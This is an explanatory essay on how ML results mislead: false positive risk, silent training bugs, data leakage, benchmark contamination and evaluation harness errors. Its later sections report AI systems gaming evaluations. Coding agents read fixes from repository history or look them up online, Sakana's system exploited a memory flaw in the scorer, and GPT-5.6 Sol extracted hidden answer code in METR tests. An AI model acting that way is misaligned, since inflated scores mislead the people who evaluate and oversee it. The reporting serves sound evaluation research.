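Bayes' rule is a theorem, so critics of these calculations dispute the inputs. Colquhoun, who did much to popularise the false positive risk, concedes that "we hardly ever have a valid value for this prior", meaning the probability, before the experiment, that there is a real effect. Loiselle and Ramchandra (2015), in *A counterview of 'An investigation of the false discovery rate'*, disagree with him and call a prior of 0.1 "wholly unrealistic" for experimental science. The statisticians George Casella and Roger Berger argued in 1987 that most researchers would put the probability that their experiment has no effect to find below 10%, since people don't run experiments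 they expect to fail.

In *A response to critiques of 'The reproducibility of research'*, Colquhoun (2019) argues that most bright ideas turn out to be wrong, and says he prefers a rough estimate of the right quantity to an exact calculation of the wrong one. Evidence from websites supports his claim about bright ideas. Kohavi and Chen report that success rates of about 10–20% are the most common for changes to a site, even though the people who design those changes presumably expect them to help.

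A more technical attack comes from Georgi Georgiev, who runs a company that makes A/B testing tools, in Analytics Toolkit's *False Positive Risk in A/B Testing*. He makes three main complaints about the table of company risks:

- The published success rates count significant results. They include flukes and leave out real effects that the tests missed, so they don't give the share of ideas that work.
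- Power refers to one chosen effect size, whereas real effects come in many sizes.
- The results of other tests shouldn't decide how an analyst reads this one, because a record of small effects biases her against a large effect that is real.

He concludes that the published risks are probably too high. In his simulation, where half of the changes were useless or harmful and each group had 20 million users, the risk was only about 1.2%. Harmful changes rarely show a significant improvement, which keeps the number of flukes down.

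Kohavi's reply to the first complaint, also in the margin of the 2022 paper, is that a company can work back from its win rate, the share of tests that show a significant improvement. With power of 80% and α at 0.025, the share of useless ideas is

π = (power − win rate) / (power − α)

For a win rate of 10%, this gives 90% and raises the false positive risk only from 22% to 23%. For a win rate of 33%, it lowers the risk from about 6% to about 4.5%.

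The win rate also limits the share of wins that can be flukes, regardless of power. If useless ideas win 2.5% of the time, flukes can account for wins in at most 2.5% of a company's tests. For a company that wins 10% of the time, that is at most a quarter of its wins. If half of its ideas are useless, the share is an eighth, and lower if many of those ideas do harm. Georgiev's argument could therefore cut the 22% by half or more, but working out the exact reduction would require a detailed record of effects.

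*False Discovery in A/B Testing* analyzes one such record, containing 4,964 measured effects from 2,766 experiments on a commercial platform. Using three methods, it estimates that about 70% of all the effects are truly zero and that 18% to 25% of the results significant at the 5% level are false. That range is close to the figure Kohavi and his co-authors gave for companies with a 10% success rate, and far above 1.2%.

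Nobody has a comparable record for bugs in machine learning, so the objection still holds there. Colquhoun offers a partial solution, which he credits to Matthews. Researchers start with the conclusion they want to reach and calculate what they would have had to believe beforehand. For example, a researcher with a p-value close to 0.05 who wants a false positive risk of only 5% must have been 87% sure the effect was real before doing the experiment, and few readers would accept that assumption.

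The same method works for bugs. Someone who thinks that half of all experiments have a bug will put the chance of a bug at 80% after a strange result if they believe that buggy experiments produce such a result four times as often as clean ones. Someone who thinks that 5% have a bug must believe that buggy experiments produce it 76 times as often to reach the same figure. Two colleagues who disagree about Gao's figure can at least find out whether they disagree about how common bugs are, how much more often buggy experiments produce the result, or both.

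They may not need to settle it. Georgiev proposes that experimenters set their thresholds by weighing costs against benefits, and this approach suits debugging well. If a check takes an hour and catches 80% of bugs, and building on a false result would waste 40 hours, the check saves time on average whenever the probability of a bug is above about 3%.

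## Training errors that raise no error message

Many bugs in training code can produce a strange result while the loss still falls as it should. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks training runs at Amazon. In September and October 2026, the system found 61 problems across three training frameworks (the libraries that carry out the training procedure) and five language models, and 32 of those problems were silent.

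### From the data to the saved weights

A training program first pairs each example with its correct answer. Errors at this step include Karpathy's mirrored pictures with unmirrored labels and next-token targets that are off by one. In the text "the cat sat down", the target after "the" is "cat", so the program has to shift the words by one place to get the targets. Without the shift, the model learns to copy its input, as in Karpathy's off-by-one example. A double shift is harder to notice. Some loss functions shift the words themselves, so if the programmer has already shifted them while preparing the data, the model learns to predict "sat" after "the". The loss starts too high but still falls, because the word after next is partly predictable.

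The code printed in *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability* (2024), a blog post by a developer of the widely used transformers library, shifts the labels twice, once when it assembles a batch and again when it computes the loss. The post is about a different silent bug, and its comparison is still fair because all the runs share the double shift.

When a model trains on conversations, a loss mask marks the tokens that count towards the loss, normally only those in the replies. Wen and colleagues found that the mask for the open model GLM-5.3-Flash left out the token that ends a reply, so the model got no training in when to stop. Mistakes in the chat template, which sets the layout of the conversation, cause similar problems.

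An attention mask stops each token from drawing on later ones. If a programmer leaves it out, the model can copy the next word from its input instead of predicting it. Its loss is then very low, but it writes poorly because there is no later text to copy when it generates its own. The mask should also keep documents apart when the program packs several short ones into one long sequence to save time. If it doesn't, the model may use a football report as context for a recipe, a subtler fault because the loss still goes down.

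Rearranging a table of numbers with the wrong command can also mix information between the examples in a batch. In *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, Karpathy says he has come across this a few times. He also mentions people who meant to clip the gradients, the quantities that determine how each weight should change, but clipped the loss instead. Above the clipping limit the loss is constant, so its gradient is zero and the model learns nothing from the examples it gets most wrong.

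The next step changes the weights, and rounding can undo that change even when the gradient is correct. Wen and colleagues examined a run that stored its weights in bf16, a compact number format with two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart. At the run's learning rate, a typical change to a weight is about 0.000005, so the new value rounds back to the old one. In a sample of weights that should have changed in one step, 92% didn't, and the loss looked normal.

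Some layers behave differently in training and in testing. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step, so that the network doesn't depend on any one of them. Before a test, the programmer has to turn dropout off by putting the model into evaluation mode. If she forgets, she tests the model with perhaps a tenth of its units switched off, and its score is usually lower and varies from run to run. If she forgets only for the baseline, her new method appears to perform better. Czech Technical University's *Training neural networks*, a set of course slides on debugging, lists this mistake among the common problems with running a trained model, along with wrong preprocessing and failing to load the weights.

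Saving and loading a model can also change it. In a bug report on Keras, a library for building neural networks, a user trained a tiny model to 100% accuracy, saved it, loaded it again and got 50%. Often the fault is in the user's script, which loads the wrong checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights). A script that takes the last file in alphabetical order will choose "step-9000" over "step-10000".

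### Why learning hides the fault

A network adapts to a consistent fault much as it adapts to the data, because adapting to either lowers the loss. If a program swaps the red and blue channels of every picture, the network learns to recognise tomatoes as blue. If a bug mixes other examples from the batch into each input, the network learns to ignore them. The resulting model is slightly worse than it should be, but the researcher has no correct run to compare it with.

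A network can adapt only to faults that are present while it learns. If the colours are swapped in testing but not in training, the network has had no chance to adapt, and accuracy drops. Faults in evaluation mode, saving and loading therefore tend to produce larger surprises than faults in the training data.

A partial fault is also easy to miss because the healthy part of the model keeps improving. On one setup that Wen and colleagues checked, a small group of weights in DeepSeek-V4-Flash received eight times the correct gradient because the program added it up across eight GPUs (graphics chips) twice. Everything else trained as usual. BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, trained for three and a half months on 384 GPUs. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that its loss curve looked healthy while weights diverged between GPUs.

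Even a badly damaged model will show a falling loss. When one framework loaded OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, it transposed one weight matrix in each of the model's 32 expert blocks. The matrices were square, so their dimensions still matched and the program raised no error. Training started at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, which is worse than the loss of about 12.2 from guessing evenly among some 200,000 tokens. The loss then fell, which by itself looked like success, but someone who knew roughly where it should start would have stopped the run at once.

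### The averaging error of October 2024

A larger batch of examples gives a steadier estimate of the gradient but needs more memory. Gradient accumulation reduces the memory needed by splitting the batch into micro-batches, processing them one at a time and adding up their gradients before updating the weights. The result should be the same as processing the whole batch at once, apart from rounding.

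In October 2024 many people learned that it wasn't. Their libraries computed the mean loss per token in each micro-batch and then averaged those means. Suppose one micro-batch has 10 tokens with a mean loss of 2, and another has 90 tokens with a mean loss of 1. The correct calculation is

(10 × 2 + 90 × 1) / 100 = 1.1

while averaging the two means gives

(2 + 1) / 2 = 1.5

The error affects learning as well as the displayed number. Each token should have a weight of 1/100, but the faulty formula gives a token in the short micro-batch a weight of 1/20 and one in the long micro-batch 1/180, so the first counts nine times as much as the second.

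Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024) describes an error in gradient accumulation, which adds up the gradients from several micro-batches before each update to the model. Unsloth makes software for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. Its two developers, Daniel and Michael Han, kept the total batch at 16 examples and varied the size of the micro-batches. More accumulation steps always gave a higher loss. Adding up the gradients in a more precise number format didn't help, which counted against a popular theory that rounding was the cause. When they removed the division by the number of tokens, the loss curves coincided, so the division had to be at fault. The article credits a user named Zhaofeng with discovering the error in 2021 and Benjamin Marie with rediscovering it a week before the article appeared.

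Unsloth's own algebra shows that the two formulas agree when all the sequences have the same length. This is often the case in the first, largest stage of training, where programs cut text into equal pieces, so Unsloth overstated the problem when it wrote that everyone's training runs were hurt. Fine-tuning on conversations of very different lengths is more likely to be affected. The post's proof that the faulty loss is always too high assumes that short and long texts have the same total loss. Without that assumption, the faulty loss can also be too low. If the 10 tokens have a mean loss of 1 and the 90 have a mean of 2, the true mean is 1.9 and the faulty one is still 1.5.

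The error affected the training program in Hugging Face's transformers library and many similar programs. Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) announced a fix a day after Unsloth's post. The corrected code adds up the token losses from all the micro-batches and divides once by the total number of tokens that count toward the loss. It has to fetch all the micro-batches in advance to count those tokens. *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability* shows that training on several GPUs has the same flaw, because each GPU has only its own token count. An exact result requires extra communication between the GPUs, and the post leaves users to decide whether that is worth the time.

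It is unclear how much harm the error did. With gradient accumulation, the fine-tuned weights ended up between 0.0196 and 0.0286 away from those of a run that processed the whole batch at once, while rounding alone produces a distance of about 0.007. These distances don't measure test performance, and a model's weights can move that far without the model getting noticeably worse. This may be partly why the error remained for three years after Zhaofeng found it. Hugging Face didn't fully accept that it was a bug and described it as mostly a default that users should have replaced with their own loss function, though few users would have guessed that they needed to.

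### A reward with the wrong sign

Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI described a much more visible bug in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They had people judge passages written by a version of GPT-2, trained a second model to predict those judgments, and used its predictions as a reward for the first. To keep the text fluent, they subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

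objective = reward − β × drift

where β sets the strength of the penalty.

While tidying the code, someone introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Reversing the whole objective encourages drift, and the model usually produces gibberish. Here the same bug also flipped the sign of the drift penalty, which seems to have left the model maximizing −reward − β × drift, so it wrote fluent text that people would rate as badly as possible. Raters had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit passages, and the model soon wrote nothing else.

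The researchers were asleep while the model trained and discovered the problem only after the run had finished. The program was still optimising effectively, so a check that measured only training progress could have passed. The raters read the output throughout training but had no way to stop the run. Ziegler and his colleagues suggested giving raters a way to do so, like the cord that lets any worker on a Toyota assembly line halt production.

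### Two programs that disagree about one model

A less obvious weakness of training on rewards is that it usually relies on separate sampling and training programs to give each token the same probability. The model writes answers, a scoring program rates them, and the trainer makes the tokens in good answers more probable and those in bad answers less probable. Generating text quickly and computing gradients require different software, so most systems sample with one program, such as vLLM, and train with another, such as FSDP. Both load the same weights, so their probabilities should match.

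In practice the probabilities differ slightly. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the difference to the low-level routines each program uses, the precision of its numbers and the order in which it adds them. The order matters because computers round after each addition. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100 if you add from left to right, but 101 if you add the two small numbers first.

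The update formula assumes that the trainer's probabilities produced the text. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts that Yao and colleagues reported in 2025 that sampling with vLLM and training with FSDP breaks this assumption even when the weights are identical, and that they introduced a correction. The correction multiplies each token's contribution by the trainer's probability divided by the sampler's, up to a limit. If the trainer gives a token a probability of 0.3 and the sampler gave it 0.2, the token counts 1.5 times as much. This corrects for the difference in each token's probability given the preceding text, but not for the difference in the probability of the preceding text itself.

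*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives the clearest measurements of the gap between the sampler's and the trainer's probabilities for the same token. The average gap was small, but for a few tokens the logarithms of the two probabilities differed by about 1.0, so one probability was about 2.7 times the other. To find out whether this mattered, the researchers built a sampler called VeXact that reproduces the trainer's probabilities exactly, and ran the same training with VeXact and with the original sampler.

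With vLLM, a 30-billion-parameter model improved until about step 280 and then got worse. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on competition mathematics fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the model kept improving and reached a reward of 0.753 and a mathematics score of 0.534. In a second experiment, with a smaller model and a different training algorithm, the matched run's reward stayed around 0.93. In one of the mismatched runs, the reward fell from 0.87 to 0.40 within 650 steps, partly recovered, and collapsed to almost zero after step 1,665. A standard warning measure, which tracks how far the model moves in each update, stayed nearly flat for the first 700 steps.

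Without VeXact, a researcher would probably have blamed the learning rate or the algorithm for these collapses. This is a borderline case of a silent bug, because no line of code was wrong and each program's rounding is acceptable by itself. Not every system that uses two programs will fail this way, since the same paper found that a combination of existing corrections kept training close to the matched run.

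An outright bug can produce the same symptom. If the system converts the sampled tokens to text and then tokenizes the text again, the trainer may receive different tokens from the ones the model sampled. Passing the token IDs directly to the trainer avoids this.

### What studies of silent bugs have counted

Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021) provide the most detailed survey, *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks*. They read 1,168 closed bug reports about Keras, which runs on top of TensorFlow, and found 77 reproducible silent bugs. They then asked 103 developers whether they had encountered each kind.

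| Kind of bug | Share of the 77 | Developers who had met it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 29.9% | 45% | Reported loss ignores that the last batch is smaller |
| Wrong parameter setting | 20.8% | 48% | Weights keep changing after the user sets the learning rate to zero |
| Wrong displayed message | 19.5% | 34% | Progress bar floods the screen |
| Wrong save or reload | 13% | 47% | Accuracy drops from 100% to 50% after loading |
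| Wrong resulting shape | 7.8% | 51% | Layer reports the wrong output dimensions |
| Performance degradation | 5.2% | 55% | Repeated tests use more and more memory |
| Wrong structure | 3.9% | 28% | A layer appears twice in the model |

The first example is the same averaging error that drew attention in gradient accumulation three years later. In Keras, however, it affected only the reported loss, not the training.

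The third column counts developers who remember at least one bug of that kind, so it doesn't measure the share of bugs that users notice. Developers can't remember a bug they never detected. One said of wrong parameter settings, "I may have not noticed it if the model converges anyway". All 77 bugs in the sample came from reports, so somebody had noticed each one.

Later studies suggest that silent bugs are a large part of the trouble with this software. In *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied PyTorch's compiler, which rewrites models to make them run faster. Of 296 reports that PyTorch's developers had marked as high priority, 19.2% concerned compiled models that silently gave wrong outputs, and only slightly more concerned compiler crashes. One such silent bug kept OLMo, an openly developed language model, from converging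 in training. The researchers also tried five existing testing tools on known bugs of this type, and together the tools found only 33.8%.

A researcher looking for a bug should probably start outside the model. *torchtest2* (2026) examined 28 reported PyTorch bugs, of which 13 stopped the program with an error and 6 turned out to be questions. Only 3 of the 9 silent bugs were in the model. The others were in the code around it, such as a program that shuffled the inputs and the labels separately. Nine bugs are thin evidence, but Wen and colleagues found something similar in a larger sample, where 27 of 61 problems were in other libraries that the frameworks depend on, so a researcher could miss them even after reading every line of her own code.

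Jiang and colleagues studied 88 real silent errors and built a tool, TrainCheck, that learns from correct example programs which relations should hold during training. They reproduced 20 of the errors, and TrainCheck caught 18 of them within one training step. Existing methods caught two, according to the University of Michigan's *Improving AI models* (2025).

Like the counts of coding errors in other fields, these studies don't show how often a run with a bug produces a strange result. The closest figure is a count by Wen and colleagues, in which at least 16 of 32 silent problems were in runs that had passed the whole-run checks. Those checks cover whether training follows its recipe and stays stable, but not the value of the loss, so the gpt-oss run whose loss began at 17.08 also passed.

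## Test answers that reach the model and scorers that can be fooled

A model's test score can overstate the ability the test is meant to measure, even when the training run was flawless. Sometimes information about the test answers reaches the model during training, selection or testing, which researchers call leakage. In other cases, the model exploits a weakness in the scoring program and gets credit for work it hasn't done.

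### How answers leak in

The best records of leakage come from research that uses a model's accuracy as evidence for a scientific claim, for example that gene activity predicts cancer. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. By May 2024, their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields.

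The two researchers collected whatever reviews they could find, so these totals don't show how common leakage is. One review in law found errors in 156 of 171 papers, while one in neuroimaging found them in 18 of 122. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), the preprint of the 2023 paper, gave a slightly higher count of 329 papers and treated it as a lower bound.

Kapoor and Narayanan sort eight forms of leakage into three groups. In the table below, a feature is a measurement a model receives as input, such as a patient's age. The examples are illustrative.

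| Group | Form of leakage | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No clean separation of training and test data | No test set | Measuring accuracy on the training examples |
| | Joint pre-processing | Filling in missing values with averages over all the data |
| | Joint feature selection | Using all the labels to pick the most predictive features |
| | Duplicates | The same X-ray in both sets |
| Illegitimate features | A feature that gives away the answer | Predicting high blood pressure from a prescription for it |
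| Test data unlike the cases of interest | Temporal leakage | Training on 2015 to "predict" 2010 |
| | Non-independence | Two scans of one patient, one in each set |
| | Sampling bias | Testing only on clear-cut cases |

This is a broader use of the word than most, because a test on clear-cut cases inflates the score without giving the model any information about the answers.

Kapoor and Narayanan also reran four studies from leading political science journals. Each claimed that complex models predict civil wars better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. One study had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, and another had used features that stood in for the outcome. Readers could not have found these errors from the papers alone. Once the errors were corrected, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression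 in any of the four studies.

The project grew out of a Princeton seminar that questioned claims about ever more accurate prediction, so general doubt seems to have prompted the check, rather than the size of one result. Impressive results can also go unchecked for years. A prominent cancer paper published in *Nature* in 2020 was cited more than 600 times before anyone found its leakage, according to AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*.

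### Choosing features before splitting the data

Joint feature selection can make pure noise look like a discovery. The statisticians Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman give the standard example in their textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*:

1. Take 50 examples and randomly label half of them "sick" and half "healthy".
2. Give each example 5,000 random numbers as its features. None of them has anything to do with the labels, so any method will be wrong about 50% of the time on new examples.
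3. Using all 50 examples, keep the 100 features that correlate most strongly with the labels.
4. Estimate the error by cross-validation. Split the examples into five groups, train a classifier on four of them and test it on the fifth, then repeat until every group has served as the test group.

The estimated error is about 3%.

The fault is in step 3. With only 50 examples, about 2% of random features, or 100 of the 5,000, will by chance have a correlation with the labels stronger than 0.33 in either direction. One such feature would predict the right label only about two times in three, but a hundred of them together nearly determine it. These chance correlations also hold in the test group, because its labels helped to choose the features, but they would disappear on new examples.

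The fix is to split the data before step 3 and choose the features again each time, using only the four training groups. The estimate then returns to about 50%. The textbook allows one exception, for screening that ignores the labels, such as keeping the features that vary most. But *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (2019) argues that even such screening can bias the estimate.

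The mistake can look innocent in a realistic study. *K-fold cross-validation*, a page of Stanford University course notes, gives an example with 200 people and 1,000 measurements of gene activity. The researcher uses everyone's data to choose the 20 most significant genes before cross-validating.

The mistake in the textbook example was deliberate, so finding it didn't depend on anyone being surprised by the result. An error rate of 3% is absurd only to someone who knows that the labels are random. In a real cancer study, it would be exciting and just about believable. Leakage can also be mild. If it made a true error rate of 30% look like 25%, few people would think to check.

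### Benchmarks in the training data

Language models learn from internet text, and many benchmarks (the standard tests researchers use to compare models) are online too. When benchmark questions get into the training data, researchers call this contamination. Developers can find and delete exact copies, but near-duplicates are harder to find. A forum post that solves the same problem with different numbers may share few phrases with the original and still teach the model how to answer it. Researchers suspect contamination in many scores, including those of Alibaba's Qwen models on mathematics tests.

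Coding benchmarks are particularly exposed to these problems. SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of real bug reports and requests from 12 open-source Python projects that the developers have since resolved. A model receives the report and the code as it was before the fix, and must write its own fix without seeing the tests. It passes if the tests that used to fail now succeed and the others still do. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

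The original fix may have been in a model's training data. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (2025) asked models to find the files that needed editing, with so little information that the task should have been impossible. The models did six times better on SWE-bench Verified than on the comparison benchmarks. The most likely explanation is that they had seen many of the problems before.

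### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped create. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons, faulty tests and contamination. A different surprise led OpenAI to each.

The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI asked whether the remaining failures were the models' fault or the benchmark's. It picked the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers examined each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or 82 problems:

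- In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentions.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description didn't ask for. One description covered a single bug, while its tests covered three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for o3. But the 82 problems are about 16% of the benchmark's 500, so a model that solved all the others would score about 84%. The slowdown near 81% may have come largely from the tests.

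GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and this success was the clue to contamination. In one problem, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from a particular release of the software.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each problem, over as many as 15 turns. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem given only its ID number. GPT-5 had the answers while it asked, so it could have given some away, although OpenAI used another model to check for this. The audit also doesn't show how many points memorization adds to a typical score.

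Faulty tests lower a score and contamination raises it, but the two effects don't simply cancel out. A test that requires a name that isn't in the task description will reject a good original solution and accept a memorized one, so the worst tests favor memorization the most. The *SWE-bench Verified* page from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

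### Fixes in the repository's history

Answers can also leak during the test. A coding agent is a language model that can run commands, read files and often search the web. To test one on an old bug, the evaluation harness gives it a copy of the project's repository, which contains the code and a record of every change. The harness sets the code back to its state before the fix, but the fix is still in the copy unless someone also deletes the later records.

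In 2025 people noticed agents searching SWE-bench's repositories for these later changes. They apparently discovered the leak from this behaviour, not from an implausible score. The benchmark's maintainers had written code to remove the later history, but some of it remained.

The same leak turned up in a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes how Poolside, a company that trains coding models, found it. One model's score had jumped by 20% over a weekend to about 64%, which would have put it ahead of much larger models. The team was "immediately suspicious", partly because the jump was so large and partly because no similar jump appeared on other benchmarks. They soon found that the agent was reading the fix in the repository's history.

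Removing the history did not end the problem. When the team read more of the agent's work, they found it looking for the original solutions online, and they saw similar behaviour in other companies' agents. If they had stopped at the first fault, which was a good explanation for the surprising jump, they would have kept trusting an inflated score. Telling the agent not to look up solutions reduced the behaviour but did not stop it. Blocking all internet access would break some of the tests and remove a tool that programmers normally use.

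In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain measured how much such lookups matter. Jain works at Cursor, which makes a coding assistant and its own model, Composer 2.5. On SWE-bench Pro, an automated audit flagged 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful attempts as having retrieved the known fix. Jain then removed the repository history and restricted internet access.

| Model | Score on SWE-bench Pro, normal setup | Score with history and web closed |
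|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Max) | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |

Jain's study set out to measure how widespread the behaviour was, and Jain doesn't mention a suspicious score as the reason for it. A company produced these figures for its own model and a competitor's, but its own model comes out worse. Some of the drop may also come from losing legitimate uses of the web.

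A model that retrieves an answer may not have needed it. Opus 4.8 retrieved fixes for 63% of the problems it solved, or about 55 of its 87.1 points, but blocking access to the history and the web lowered its score by only 14 points. It could apparently solve about three quarters of those problems unaided. For the older Claude Opus 4.6, the drop was under one point. A leak can therefore have little effect on a benchmark for a long time, then begin to matter when a more resourceful model arrives.

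### Sakana AI's hundredfold speed-up

A scoring program can also give full marks for a wrong answer. In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models to write kernels, the small programs that do calculations on a graphics chip. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports a claimed speed-up of 10 to 100 times over ordinary code in PyTorch, the standard machine learning library. The median gain on the tasks the system improved was about 1.5 times, so the headline figure came from the extreme cases.

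Outsiders found the fault within days. The newsletter Import AI (2025) credits a Twitter user who examined some of the kernels. Another user measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model*. Lucas Beyer, then at OpenAI, traced the problem to a subtle error in the code. He also said Sakana should have stopped to think when two runs of its benchmark gave wildly different results.

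Sakana acknowledged that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in some cases. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a common trick of this type. The scorer runs the ordinary code to get the right answer, then runs the new kernel and reads the result from memory. If the kernel does nothing, the scorer may read the old answer, which is still in memory, and record a correct result with almost no running time.

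Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, said the real gain would probably be closer to 10% to 100% (Techmeme, *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*). In September the company published a revised study, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which reports false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times on the benchmark the company had used. Excluding the tasks that allowed such tricks lowered the average speed-up on 200 tasks from 3.13 times to 1.49 times.

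A few false results can inflate an average. If 98 tasks have a speed-up of 1.5 and two have a false speed-up of 80, the average is about 3.1.

A hundredfold gain over a widely used library is very hard to believe, which is probably why it drew the outsiders' attention, but Sakana still published it. The faulty kernels also stayed in circulation after the correction, because the company had released about 30,000 kernels for others to use. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares its own kernels with Sakana's only after rejecting those that appear to game the scorer.

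### One model, measured at 11 hours or 270

Sakana could still report an average after excluding the tasks with loopholes. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, had more difficulty evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gives models software tasks that take a skilled person different amounts of time, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the 50% time horizon.

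METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
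|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

The range is so wide because the estimate for a strong model depends largely on the long tasks, and there are few of them. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of those long tasks.

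None of the three treatments is clearly right. Counting a cheating attempt as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting it as a failure assumes the model couldn't have done the task honestly. Jain's results for Opus 4.8 suggest that counting it as a failure can be too harsh, although they concern a different model and different tasks. Discarding the attempts assumes the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on the remaining ones of similar length.

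METR ran this check because it routinely looks for cheating, not because of the size of the estimate. It would have done the same if the first figure had been two hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts 11.3 hours roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, so that figure would not have made anyone suspicious.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was probably not far beyond its competitors. This argument from base rates makes 270 hours hard to believe, but it doesn't show that 11.3 hours is correct. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

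## Tokenizers, chat templates and answer extraction

An evaluation harness can also mark a model's correct answers wrong because of ordinary mistakes in how it presents questions and reads replies. These mistakes usually lower scores, and they are most misleading when they affect only one side of a comparison. A new method can then appear to beat its baseline only because the harness parsed the baseline's answers incorrectly.

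### One question, from prompt to score

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. One of its questions is how the 2008 financial crisis affected America's international reputation. The right answer is A, that it damaged support for the American model of political economy and capitalism. A model that has learned this can still be marked wrong because of problems at several steps in the evaluation.

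The harness builds a prompt from the question, the four lettered options and the word "Answer:", and the tokenizer splits this text into tokens. Many tokenizers attach a space to the word after it, so "A" with a space in front and "A" without one are different tokens. In the model's training text, "Answer:" was nearly always followed by the version with the space. If a programmer accidentally leaves a space at the end of the prompt, the tokenizer makes that space a separate token, and the model has to continue with the bare "A", which rarely appeared in that position in training. The model may then give some other token a higher probability, although the prompt looks the same on a screen with or without the extra space.

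A model trained for conversation also needs its chat template, whose markers separate the user's words from the model's. Many templates begin with a start-of-text token, and many tokenizers add one automatically, so the prompt can end up with two. The effect may be small and therefore easy to miss. If the program leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering, perhaps by adding an option E to a multiple-choice question. If the program uses another model's template, the tokenizer splits the unfamiliar markers into brackets and letters, which look like stray code around the question.

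According to RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a set of lecture notes, researchers now usually give MMLU questions without worked examples and have the model write the letter of its answer, always choosing its most probable token. Reasoning models write out their thoughts first. If the harness stops the output after 1,000 tokens and the model needs 1,400, the output never includes a letter. This affects hard questions most because they take the most reasoning.

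The harness then extracts the answer. Suppose the correct answer is A. A program that searches for "Answer: A" will mark "The correct option is (A)" wrong because it finds no match. A looser program that takes the first capital letter standing alone will mark "A financial crisis usually weakens a country's reputation, so the answer is C" correct, because it reads the opening "A" as the answer.

Before comparing the answer with the key, the harness normalizes both by putting them into one standard form. For a letter, that may only mean treating "a" and "A" as the same. Numbers need more care, since "1/2", "0.5" and "50%" can all be right. Finally, the key itself may be wrong.

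A researcher who uses an open model through a hosting company doesn't control every setting that affects its answers. Two hosts can load the same weights but use different chat templates, number formats or default length limits, and so return different answers to the same question. If she runs her own model locally and the baseline through a host, some of the difference in scores may come from the host.

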